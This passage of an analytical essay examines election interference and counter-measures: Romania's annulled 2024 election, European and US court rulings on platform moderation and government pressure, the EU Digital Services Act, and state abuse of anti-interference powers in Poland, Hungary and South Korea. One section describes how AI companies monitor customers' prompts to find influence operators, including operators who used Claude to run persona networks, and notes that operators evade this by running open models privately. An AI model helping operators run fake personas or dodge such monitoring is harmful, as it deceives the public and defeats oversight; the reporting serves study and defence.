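The commission asked for "genuine and objective doubts" rather than proof that the irregularities changed the result, because it thought requiring proof would set too high a standard. Some countries are stricter, and the commission listed Romania among those that seem to require that irregularities more likely than not affected the result.

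The commission also warned against treating online success as evidence of cheating. A candidate does not break spending rules just because their videos spread widely, and a court has to ask whether support from third parties broke any rule. The commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could ever justify annulment.

The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH concluded, in *Venice Commission*, that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. This was APADOR-CH's conclusion, not the commission's, but it is hard to dispute on two points. The judges gave Georgescu no hearing, and they relied on a general duty to oversee presidential elections instead of the specific article on annulment, which refers to fraud that changes the ranking of candidates. The fifth condition is less clear-cut. Iohannis had published the notes but not the evidence behind them, so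 outsiders could not check the allegations.

### Two cases in Strasbourg

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). The right to free elections in the European Convention covers only "the choice of the legislature". Three judges agreed that Romania's president is not part of the legislature, because the president can send a bill back to parliament once but cannot propose or adopt one. They also held that the right to a fair trial does not cover disputes about standing for office. Georgescu also invoked free expression and association but gave no arguments for either. In a *Q&A* (2025) published the day after it announced the decision in March, the court stressed that it had judged neither the fairness of the election nor the annulment.

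A few months later the same court heard the opposite complaint. Three former British MPs, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, argued that their government had done too little about Russian interference. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the court accepted that a state may have a duty to protect its elections from a hostile state if there is a real risk that interference would destroy the essence of the right to vote freely. But it unanimously found no violation, because two parliamentary committees had investigated and parliament had since passed three relevant laws. States also have a wide choice of means, since there is no consensus on what works.

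The judges added that defensive measures must not restrict speech disproportionately, especially before an election, and must take into account the risk of abuse by states "seeking to interfere in the outcome of their own elections". De Naeyer (2026) reports in *The Bradshaw Show* that the judgment is now final.

One of the judges, András Jakab, wanted clearer guidance. He thought stronger defences were justified against interference from less democratic countries. He also argued that free expression obliges states to ensure that social media users know whether a post comes from a real person. Such a duty would address synthetic consensus directly, and it could still allow pseudonyms, because Jakab put real people who use them in a separate category.

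*Bradshaw* gives states room to pass laws and hold inquiries between elections, but it does not settle whether they may cancel a vote. Because the European court decided the Georgescu case on a narrow ground, it has yet to decide whether annulling an election over an online campaign can violate the right to free elections. A government that annulled a parliamentary election for similar reasons could not expect to avoid a ruling on that question.

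### The rerun and the case against TikTok

Early in 2025, Georgescu led the polls while facing six charges, including undermining the constitutional order and lying about his campaign finances, according to *Hard-right candidate Georgescu loses appeal against Romanian elections in EU court*. In March the electoral bureau rejected his new candidacy, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. The court had already barred another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, in October 2024 because of her statements and behaviour. Barring a candidate for her views is militant democracy in the strict sense, whereas the judges annulled the election because they objected to how a campaign had operated.

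George Simion, also a nationalist, won 41% in the first round of the rerun in May 2025. He and Georgescu had won about 37% between them the previous November. Annulling the first election therefore did not reduce this support, which suggests that TikTok had at most helped Georgescu gather support that already existed. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, then beat Simion in the runoff. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result too, citing foreign interference and the December ruling, but the judges refused.

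Meanwhile, on 5 December 2024, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks (InfoRadar, 2024). It then opened formal proceedings over those risks under the Digital Services Act (BROD, *Undermining democracy*, 2024). TikTok's own figures, in InfoRadar (2025), suggest why the Commission acted. The company blocked 4.4 million fake likes and 1.6 million fake follow requests between 5 and 14 December, but it had taken most of its action against fake accounts and content only after the first round. The figures do not show which candidates the fake likes were meant to help. Even so, such proceedings put the burden on the company, whereas annulling the election cancelled people's votes.

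### Was the annulment justified?

Defenders of the annulment can make a good case without mentioning Russia. Campaign finance rules apply to every candidate, whatever their views, and Georgescu declared no spending while a supporter paid $381,000 to people who promoted him. Courts could never enforce those rules if they had to prove how many votes hidden money won. The contest for second place was also so close that a small distortion could have changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff. If the judges had waited, they might have had to remove a president-elect.

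Some defenders rely on weaker evidence. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from the Polish institute PISM, treats the affair as proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere in Western democracies, but the declassified notes did not prove that Russia had run the campaign.

Critics overstate their case too. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) emphasizes that 797 of the accounts were older than TikTok itself. Stiripesurse.ro's *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* reports the SRI's plausible explanation that TikTok had taken over existing accounts from an earlier app, Musical.ly. But Brussels Signal is right that a Telegram group for coordinating supporters is normal in politics. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* also offers critics a simpler explanation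 for the result, a protest vote against the established parties.

On the evidence available on 6 December, the undeclared money justified a criminal investigation, and it might have justified annulment if the judges had shown how it could have changed the ranking. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. Georgescu had risen so fast that the money could conceivably have had an effect that large, but a court that cancels nine million votes should explain why it thinks so. It would have been easier to argue that the hidden campaign changed the order of Lasconi and Ciolacu, who were 2,700 votes apart, but the judges would have had to show that it took more votes from one than from the other. The evidence about coordinated accounts added little, because most of the accounts that TikTok had examined seemed to belong to real supporters.

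The authorities caused much of the urgency themselves. On 20 November the electoral bureau ordered TikTok to remove unlabelled material promoting Georgescu, but the SRI found some of it still visible on election day. The defence council had the intelligence for four days, and the judges confirmed the result without requesting it. If they had requested it on 28 November, there would have been time to hear Georgescu and question TikTok before the runoff.

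Even on 6 December, postponing the runoff for a few weeks would have been milder than starting the election again. Romanian law did not clearly provide for either a postponement or the annulment. The annulment also deprived Lasconi of her place in the runoff, and she called it illegal. Iohannis had convened the council and chosen when to publish the notes, and the ruling kept him in office until he resigned in February. Nothing suggests that he acted to stay in office, but a court should be especially careful to hear the other side when an incumbent supplies the evidence and gains time in office from the ruling.

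## What changes when platforms and AI companies do the detecting?

Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a political party in Germany, but Facebook can close a party's page without a court ruling. In early 2019, Facebook blocked the page of Der III. Weg ("The Third Path"), a small neo-Nazi party that no court had banned, over a post it classified as hate speech. Four days before the European election that May, the Constitutional Court provisionally ordered Facebook to restore the page until the vote was over. The judges reasoned that the party could not rerun a lost campaign, while Facebook would suffer little from hosting the page for a few days. They left open how far constitutional rights bind a private company.

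Constitutions mainly restrain states, because a state can jail people and they cannot easily leave it. Facebook's users have agreed to its terms and can leave, at least in principle. That contrast is weaker when much of a campaign takes place on a few platforms, and German civil courts have placed some similar limits on platforms. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook must tell users before it suspends their accounts, explain why and let them reply. American courts do not impose such duties on platforms under the First Amendment.

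A company that searches for persona networks therefore does not have to meet the NPD test or any other test of danger. The law still protects the company's right to moderate, limits how officials may pressure it and, in Europe, gives it duties.

### Rules that platforms write for themselves

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts a network as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if it pursues a strategic goal and fake accounts are central to it. Meta's automated systems remove most fake accounts, often within minutes of registration. Investigators look for the networks that survive. They start from a lead, such as a few accounts that share a device, and follow logins, payments and page administrators to the rest. They remove the whole network at once so the operator can't learn from piecemeal removals which accounts exposed it. Meta's stated policy is to ignore what the accounts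 post and whether the operator is foreign.

This rule applies only when fake accounts are central, which keeps it aimed mainly at faked support. But a company can change its rules at any time. In September 2021, ten days before a German federal election, Facebook removed just under 150 accounts, pages and groups run by people in Querdenken, a movement against Covid restrictions. These were real organisers, some of whom also used duplicate accounts. Facebook said they had worked together to break its rules on health misinformation, hate speech and incitement, and it created a new category for such cases, "coordinated social harm", which it announced in a blog post. It left other Querdenken material up, and some of what it removed may have deserved removal. But a German government that wanted to act against a protest movement just before an election would have needed a statute and would have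 had to defend it in court.

### The right to moderate

American platforms can defend this freedom with Justice Elena Kagan's argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Texas had barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. Kagan compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page. She reasoned that choosing what to leave out is expression, even if the editor leaves out very little, and that a state may not override that choice to achieve its own idea of "speech nirvana". The justices sent both cases back without striking down either law. The lower courts had looked mainly at feeds and ignored other services the laws might cover, such as private messaging.

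A platform hardly needs this protection to remove a persona network. Even under the Texas law, it could have closed fifty accounts because one person ran them, since that reason is unrelated to viewpoint. The ruling matters more to real people suspended by mistake, because legislatures will find it harder to make the platform reinstate them. Both states had also required platforms to explain removals to users. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while another thought platforms could expand their existing complaints systems. The Supreme Court left that question open.

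Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the protection covers decisions made by AI. If people decide which posts to exclude and write an algorithm to find them, she thought the First Amendment protects the result, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an owner who has an AI tool remove "hateful" content and leaves a language model to determine what counts as hateful. A program that applies a written rule about shared devices resembles her first example, while a model prompted to remove whatever looks inauthentic resembles her second. EPIC, an American privacy group, also reads the majority opinion narrowly, as clearly protecting only a platform's enforcement of its own guidelines. If that reading prevails, platforms will have a legal reason to write down what their detectors are meant to find.

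### Persuasion and coercion

Officials can't avoid the First Amendment by making a company do the suppressing for them. The National Rifle Association (NRA) sued Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, accusing her of pressing insurers to drop it after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may not try to "coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA*. Officials may still argue for their own position, so courts have to separate attempts to convince from attempts to coerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains. An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit again in 2025 because the law had not been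 clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable, according to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

Vullo regulated the insurers directly, so a threat was easy to infer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) involved officials with less direct power over the companies they wrote to. In 2021 White House staff repeatedly pushed Facebook to remove posts about Covid vaccines. One official wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Colleagues publicly raised the possibility of changing the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Two states and five social media users sued, and the Court dismissed their claims 6–3 without deciding whether anyone had been coerced.

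The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Each needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. Most could not, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to act and had begun removing such posts before the officials wrote. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed, and in *Murthy Dissent* (2024) he cited a record in which Facebook attributed a February 2021 policy change to "tense conversations with the new Administration". After that change, Facebook removed posts suggesting that the coronavirus came from a laboratory, an explanation that the FBI and the CIA later favoured without being sure of it.

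Alito's example shows that the majority's test can miss cases where a platform has its own reasons to act but goes further because officials are angry. The test is also very hard for a suspended user to meet, because the officials and the platform hold the emails that could prove pressure. These plaintiffs failed even though they obtained thousands of documents.

A new administration that agreed with the plaintiffs settled the case in March 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) declared that its predecessors had "coerced social media companies". No court had ruled on that claim after a trial. The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening platforms to get protected speech removed. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* calls the ban permanent, but Particle News reports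 that it lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts. The settlement does not bind the FBI, which warned platforms about foreign influence campaigns before the 2020 election. The agencies it does bind may still give platforms information to use as they wish.

### Fifteen tips in 2020

That exception covers most of what officials do about persona networks, so it is important to determine when sharing information becomes censorship by proxy. The records of one much-disputed case are unusually complete.

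During the 2020 American election, four research groups led by the Stanford Internet Observatory ran the Election Integrity Partnership. They logged rumours about voting as numbered tickets and sometimes notified platforms. They also took outside tips, including fifteen from the Global Engagement Center, a now-closed State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. PolitiFact notes that the Partnership worked in public and described its work in *The Long Fuse* in March 2021.

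Its accusers think this was a way round the Constitution. In 2023 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee concluded that federal agencies had worked with Stanford to set up the Partnership in order to censor Americans, according to Highland County Press' *New report details how Feds partnered with universities to censor Americans' speech*. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a State Department under secretary who had been one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, published documents and argued that the Center could not lawfully target domestic speech and so outsourced the job to universities. Critics also cite a RealClearInvestigations (2023) report that platforms labelled, removed or partly blocked 35% of the web addresses that the Partnership sent them.

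The best-known answer comes from a participant, DiResta (2026), who points out in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* that the Partnership's analysts, mostly students, raised only nine of the fifteen tips with platforms and dropped the rest. Thirteen of the fifteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT or Sputnik, and none included a request to remove anything. DiResta gives the same overall results as the critics but starts with the 65% of addresses on which the platforms took no visible action. They labelled 21%, removed 13% and partly blocked 1%.

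The percentages cover everything the Partnership reported, and the Center appeared on only 2.5% of its tickets, so neither way of stating them shows what happened to the nine tips. DiResta checked the addresses in the Center's tickets and found much of the material still online and unlabeled. Five Twitter accounts had disappeared, but at least three of them had kept posting for months or years after the Partnership's work. These findings make mass removal very unlikely, although a check made six years later could miss a temporary label or temporarily reduced reach.

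Rogers based much of the case on one ticket, which reported tweets about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees. Right-wing media had presented the calls as planning for a coup. The Center's analyst wrote that the tweets had turned up in a search for foreign amplification, and that possible links to Americans ruled out investigating further. The analyst passed them on anyway because foreign outlets seemed likely to pick them up. Three days later, the same analyst filed another ticket showing that Sputnik had done so. Rogers also cited nearly half a million tweets connected with the first ticket, but that figure counts how often people tweeted about the calls, and nobody sent those tweets to Twitter for removal.

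The fifteen tips were not coercion by the standard in *Vullo*, because the Center had no regulatory power over platforms, and both the students and the platforms could refuse and often did. The accusers' argument about the Center's mandate is stronger, since a rule against investigating Americans protects them very little if an agency may pass their posts to someone who is free to investigate. One such ticket, on which the analyst openly recorded the limit on the Center's mandate, is weak evidence of a scheme, but fifteen hundred would have been serious even if all of them had been polite.

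### What European law requires

In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA) openly requires companies to manage the risks they create. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess how their services could harm elections, public debate and fundamental rights, among other things, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. If they don't, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

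Under the DSA, a platform normally has to give reasons when it restricts a post or an account, and the user then has six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to court, or to an independent dispute body whose decisions do not bind the platform. However, a platform does not have to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as bot spam. A small trader whom a detector mistakes for a spam bot may therefore never learn why the platform removed the account, while the operator of a political persona network can demand an explanation.

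Martin Husovec, the legal scholar who opposes precautionary limits on speech, thinks the DSA, read carefully, does not allow the Commission to become a Ministry of Truth. Some critics have predicted that it will, because the duty to reduce risks is vague. Platforms must assess risks from lawful material, including much disinformation, but the Commission's power to demand action is narrower. It may require measures aimed at particular content only if parliaments have made that content illegal. For lawful content, it may demand only measures that don't depend on what a post says, such as better tools for users, limits on how fast any post can spread, or limits on inauthentic behaviour. Otherwise the Commission would be making speech rules that no legislature had passed, and Husovec argues that this would remain a defect even if the rules were perfectly proportionate. Companies may still ban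 more under their own terms.

Under Husovec's test, platforms can be required to stop one operator from posing as a crowd, but not to demote pro-Russian opinions. The weak point is the freedom he leaves to companies. Even without a threat from the Commission, a platform that faces a huge fine and can't tell how much mitigation is enough has good reason to remove lawful posts that the Commission could never have ordered it to remove.

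The Commission's enforcement so far gives little support to the Ministry of Truth charge. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the first such decision, issued on 5 December 2025. X had sold the blue check marks that once showed Twitter had verified an account's owner, so anyone could make an invented person look genuine for a few dollars a month. It had also kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. None of the three breaches was a failure to remove opinions. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, reports that in a later decision the Commission faulted the shopping site AliExpress over counterfeit goods.

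The European Commission has also begun to treat poor detection of fake accounts as a possible breach. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, it criticises Meta for failing to catch fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. Meta can still contest the finding. Fraud is easier to act against than political content because scam advertisements are illegal whatever anyone thinks of their message. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), the case closest to persona networks, about TikTok and the Romanian election, was still open in October 2026. After almost two years, the Commission had not said what TikTok should have done.

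The European Democracy Shield, a programme of measures the Commission presented in November 2025, is meant to speed up such responses. It gives nobody a new power to remove posts. The programme is to support a network of fact-checkers and set up a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which is to pool warnings from EU bodies and member states that choose to join. According to eucrim, the Commission is also preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation. Quicker warnings might have helped in Romania. But if the protocol is used to pass on warnings about particular accounts, platforms will receive them through a system run by the Commission, which can fine them. That would put more pressure on a platform than any of the fifteen American tips did.

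### What AI companies can see

AI companies can find a persona network before it posts anything, because its operator must first ask a model for the text. Investigators usually begin with a suspicious account or a tip from a platform. They read the account's prompts and look for other accounts with the same payment details, internet addresses or unusual instructions, then compare the model's output with public posts. In April 2025 Anthropic described an operator who sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The operator had Claude write comments and decide when each persona should comment on, share or like a post. Anthropic could read these instructions, while a platform would have had to infer Claude's role from the accounts' behaviour.

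The method works only on an AI company's own customers. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately, as some groups already do, leaves no logs with the model's developer. Better detection by the big AI companies may therefore push the most capable operators towards models that nobody monitors, so that the companies catch mainly careless operators.

Detection by AI companies also raises different privacy concerns from detection by platforms. A search for operators in a chatbot's logs may pass through drafts, medical worries and questions that people would not ask a friend, whereas a detector on X mostly examines what people chose to publish. Anthropic has tried to limit this intrusion with Clio, a tool that summarises conversations, removes identifying details and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Clio helped to uncover a network of accounts producing search-engine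 spam, although each request looked harmless alone. But to close those accounts, somebody had to trace the pattern back to particular customers. Aggregation protects people nobody suspects, but it gives much less protection to a campaign consultant or novelist who looks like an operator because they ask for text in twenty voices.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's limit on searches, like the First Amendment's limit on censorship, applies only to the government. A company therefore needs no warrant to search its own logs, and the police can generally use what it chooses to hand over. The Fourth Amendment does apply if the company was searching on the government's behalf. Data protection law limits such searches more in Europe, where a company needs a lawful reason to process personal data and may collect only what its purpose requires.

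### Who can check the findings?

Platforms used to let outsiders test their claims. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns, including one of an operation run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. The researchers could follow a network from one platform to another. DiResta recalls that their evidence sometimes supported a platform's account of who was responsible and sometimes did not. The Observatory has since closed under political pressure. In August 2026 X announced that it had found Chinese accounts attacking data centres. X's owner was building data centres at the time, which is a good reason to want outside researchers to check the claim.

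The DSA gives researchers a legal right to such data from the largest platforms, but they have struggled to use it. Besides fining X, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It also found that Meta made it too hard to challenge moderation decisions. Meta has since made binding commitments on that second point, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

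AI companies' findings are even harder to check. Their reports quote a few prompts and name some accounts, so outsiders can examine the public posts but not the logs that connect them to an operator. Outsiders also cannot tell which operations a company saw but left out, perhaps because the customer was a government it hoped to sell to. AI companies also pass leads to platforms. If a platform suspends a real person because of a wrong lead, its notice may cite only its authenticity rule, and the person will not know that an AI company was involved. There is no public record of the tips that companies send one another, whereas Congress could publish the fifteen tips of 2020 because the students had kept a ticket for each one.

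## How do governments turn these defences against their opponents?

Governments have a motive to misuse these defences that most companies lack, because the people they accuse of serving a foreign power may be rivals who could soon defeat them in an election. An incumbent can draft a legal power so vaguely that it covers rivals, or put loyalists in charge of the body that uses it. A security service that hunts foreign propagandists can run fake personas of its own. Politicians can also use a correct finding about foreign accounts to discredit citizens who had nothing to do with those accounts.

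Laws that governments can easily abuse are common. In *Chilling Legislation* (2023), Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw counted 105 laws against false or misleading information that 78 countries passed or amended between 2011 and 2022. At the end of 2020, the Committee to Protect Journalists counted 34 journalists in prison for "false news". Most countries with such a law were therefore not jailing journalists for breaking it, though a law can also intimidate people who are never prosecuted.

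Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, studied limits on foreign funding for non-governmental organisations. Of 153 low- and middle-income countries, 39 adopted such limits between 1993 and 2012. Governments were more likely to adopt them when their countries were receiving a lot of foreign aid, and the link was stronger after a competitive election. This fits the researchers' explanation that governments saw these organisations as allies of an opposition they had only just defeated. But a close campaign could also have alerted a government to a real problem with foreign money.

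### Poland's commission on Russian influence

In May 2023, five months before a parliamentary election, Poland's governing party, Law and Justice (PiS), created a commission to investigate Russian influence between 2007 and 2022. The commission could decide that someone had harmed Poland's interests while under Russian influence, and bar that person from public office for up to ten years. Critics called the law "Lex Tusk", after the opposition leader Donald Tusk, who had been prime minister for half of that period.

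In an urgent opinion, summarised in the Council of Europe's *Poland*, the Venice Commission found the central terms of Poland's law on investigating Russian influence so vague that a parliamentary majority could easily use them to eliminate opponents. Poland had good reason to worry about Russia, and the Commission accepted that countering Russian influence was legitimate. But it saw no need for the law, since prosecutors and parliamentary inquiries could already examine what officials had done. It also questioned why the investigation covered only the years up to 2022 when Russia was still at war with Ukraine.

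The government replied in a paper published by OKO.press (2023) that the commission could not send anyone to prison and that courts could review its measures. Both points were true, but a court ruling after polling day would have been of little use to a barred candidate.

After protests from Brussels and Washington, President Andrzej Duda had the ban removed. The vague terms stayed, and the Venice Commission warned that the inquiry could still brand opponents "enemies of the state", according to Notes from Poland. In late August the PiS majority confirmed nine members of the inquiry, all PiS nominees (Associated Press, 2023).

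PiS lost its majority in October 2023. On 29 November, after three months of work, the commission published an interim report recommending that Tusk and four of his former ministers hold no post responsible for state security (Notes from Poland, *Outgoing government's Russian influence commission recommends Tusk not hold public office*, 2023). Its members objected to cooperation between Polish military counterintelligence and Russia's FSB from 2010 to 2014, which they said the politicians had supervised in a "shallow, perfunctory" way. Poor supervision may have been a serious failure, but it is different from acting for Russia, and a clearer law would have distinguished the two. The new majority dismissed all nine commission members on the evening the report came out, and Tusk became prime minister two weeks later.

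Tusk's government then set up its own commission on Russian and Belarusian influence. Its chairman, General Jarosław Stróżyk, presented findings against Antoni Macierewicz, a former PiS defence minister who had cancelled the purchase of tanker aircraft. ABC News' *Poland's commission looking into Russian influences finds ex-defense minister at fault* reports that the commission called the cancellation "diplomatic treason" and attributed it to Macierewicz's "personal aversion to partners in the EU". Disliking the EU is not Russian influence. The second commission left prosecutors to decide whether to act, but both governments used an inquiry into Russian influence to condemn decisions that may just have been bad.

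### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office could not fine or ban anyone, and it did most of its harm by publishing accusations. Viktor Orbán's government created it to identify people and organisations that served foreign interests and might influence voters. The office opened in February 2024 and was independent by law, but its president, Tamás Lánczi, had worked on Orbán's staff. He had also edited a magazine that in 2018 printed a list of civil society activists and intellectuals it linked to the financier George Soros.

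Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office could demand any information, including personal data, and no court could review its investigations. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026), the office investigated opposition parties, the Hungarian branch of Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó. Its 2025 budget was 6.2 billion forints, more than €17 million.

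Telex, another news site that the office attacked, explained the effect of these accusations in *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026). If the state calls a newspaper a foreign agent, companies hesitate to advertise in it because the government might retaliate against them too, and people become reluctant to give it information. Telex complained that the office had meanwhile ignored Kremlin propaganda in Hungary's own public media. As a target of the office, Telex was not neutral, and it admitted that the damage was hard to measure.

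Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, reached a similar view of the deterrent effect in the European Commission's case against Hungary over the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), she accepted in February 2026 that a state may act against foreign disinformation and covert attempts to influence its democracy. But she found some of the office's powers disproportionate, and thought that the threat of a stigmatising report could lead journalists to censor themselves. Her opinion does not bind the court.

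Átlátszó sued the office for damaging its reputation. The office argued that its reports were opinions, so a court could not examine whether they were true, but a Budapest court ruled for Átlátszó at first instance. The argument also undermined the office's purpose of warning the public about foreign agents, because such warnings are of little use if they are only opinions.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won two-thirds of the seats. Lánczi blamed foreign intelligence services for the defeat. On 15 June parliament removed the Sovereignty Protection Office from the constitution, as Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports, and on 30 June it abolished the office by 135 votes to 44. In *Hungary* (2026), the International Press Institute expected this to end the European Commission's lawsuit. If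 it does, the court will not rule on the law, and governments that want to copy it will face only an adviser's opinion against it.

The office did not keep Orbán in power, so such a body cannot guarantee an incumbent's victory. But the office's targets had to wait more than two years for an election, not knowing whether they would get the result they needed.

### South Korea's intelligence service in 2012

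Before South Korea's presidential election of December 2012, agents of its National Intelligence Service (NIS) posted 110,000 messages online in support of Park Geun-hye, the governing party's candidate. The messages often portrayed Park's opponents as North Korean sympathisers, according to Yoo, in *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*. The NIS defended the posts as psychological warfare against North Korea. An agency that poses as ordinary citizens to counter foreign propaganda already has the staff and accounts to attack a domestic candidate.

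Eight days before the vote, opposition politicians went to the flat of an NIS agent they suspected of posting such comments. Police examined the agent's computers and announced, three days before the vote, that they had found none. The police had thus cleared a state operator while voters were still deciding. Courts later acquitted the Seoul police chief of a deliberate cover-up.

Courts ruled five times in the case of the NIS director, Won Sei-hoon. In 2014 a court convicted him of illegal political involvement but not of election interference. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to three years in prison for neglecting "the duty of political neutrality", according to DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015). The Supreme Court ordered a new trial that July because it found the link between Won's instructions and hundreds of Twitter accounts not clear enough, as Snopes'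 *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017) explains. After the retrial Won received a four-year sentence. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling* reports that 11 of 13 Supreme Court justices finally agreed that he had broken the laws on both political involvement and election interference.

That last ruling came in April 2018, more than five years after the election and a year after Park lost the presidency over another scandal. The NIS had admitted its efforts in August 2017, when Moon Jae-in, the candidate it had worked against, was president. The agency had an obvious motive to please Moon, but the courts had their own evidence. Nobody has shown that the messages decided the election, which Park won by about a million votes.

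Like the NIS, the military's Cyber Command posted political comments, and its former commander received a two-year prison sentence, according to Asia Business Daily.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

In Poland, Hungary and South Korea, the accusations were vague, false or part of the deception. In the United States in 2026, two companies correctly identified Chinese accounts that posted against AI data centres. By then, politicians and investors were already invoking the idea of a Chinese campaign when they criticised Americans who opposed the data centres for their own reasons.

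A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum nevertheless called the opposition "not organic and local" and partly blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a giant data centre in Utah, accused a local non-profit and a political consultancy of being "cells" working for China. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, took in about $200,000 in 2024, much as it had every year for a decade. It had also filed a lawsuit against the project on behalf of five local residents. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

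On 4 June Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by Brett Guthrie, claimed there was "strong evidence" that foreign campaigns linked to China were partly behind opposition to data centers. They asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing. They relied on reports by two advocacy groups, one of them the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes cryptocurrency. Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that those reports described funding links and similar messages but did not establish that a foreign government had coordinated with any particular American campaign. Asked about it the same day, President Donald Trump said he was not worried.

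Six days later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provided evidence of a real operation. It described a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and thought probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons about data centres driving up household electricity bills, then posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the material had spread in any meaningful way, and its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed.

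OpenAI had a stake in that debate, because its models run in data centres. In the same report, it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and described a second Chinese network, connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. That interest is a reason for caution about OpenAI's explanation of why the operation matters. It is less reason to doubt the finding that hardly anyone responded, since OpenAI would have gained more sympathy from a successful attack.

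On 21 July six Republican members of the House cited this report in a letter to support their concern that foreign-linked groups "may be shaping these debates" about AI (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). OpenAI had found an attempt to shape the debate but no sign that it had worked. The members asked the Justice Department to look into groups that campaign on AI infrastructure, few of which could have had any connection with the banned accounts.

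On 27 August, X announced that its safety team had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them, about one in a thousand, were posting in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. X had a stake in that debate because its owner, Elon Musk, was building AI data centres.

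X did not name the accounts, but it published screenshots. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, noticed an unusual hashtag in them, "capacityauction", and searched for it in an archive of suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts without a single like, reply or share. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two companies had probably described parts of the same campaign, months after it had ended. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days.

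"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. This is a slight overstatement, because people can read a post without responding, and the search may have missed many of the other accounts. But people would have had to respond very differently to those accounts for them to affect a debate in which most Americans had already taken a side.

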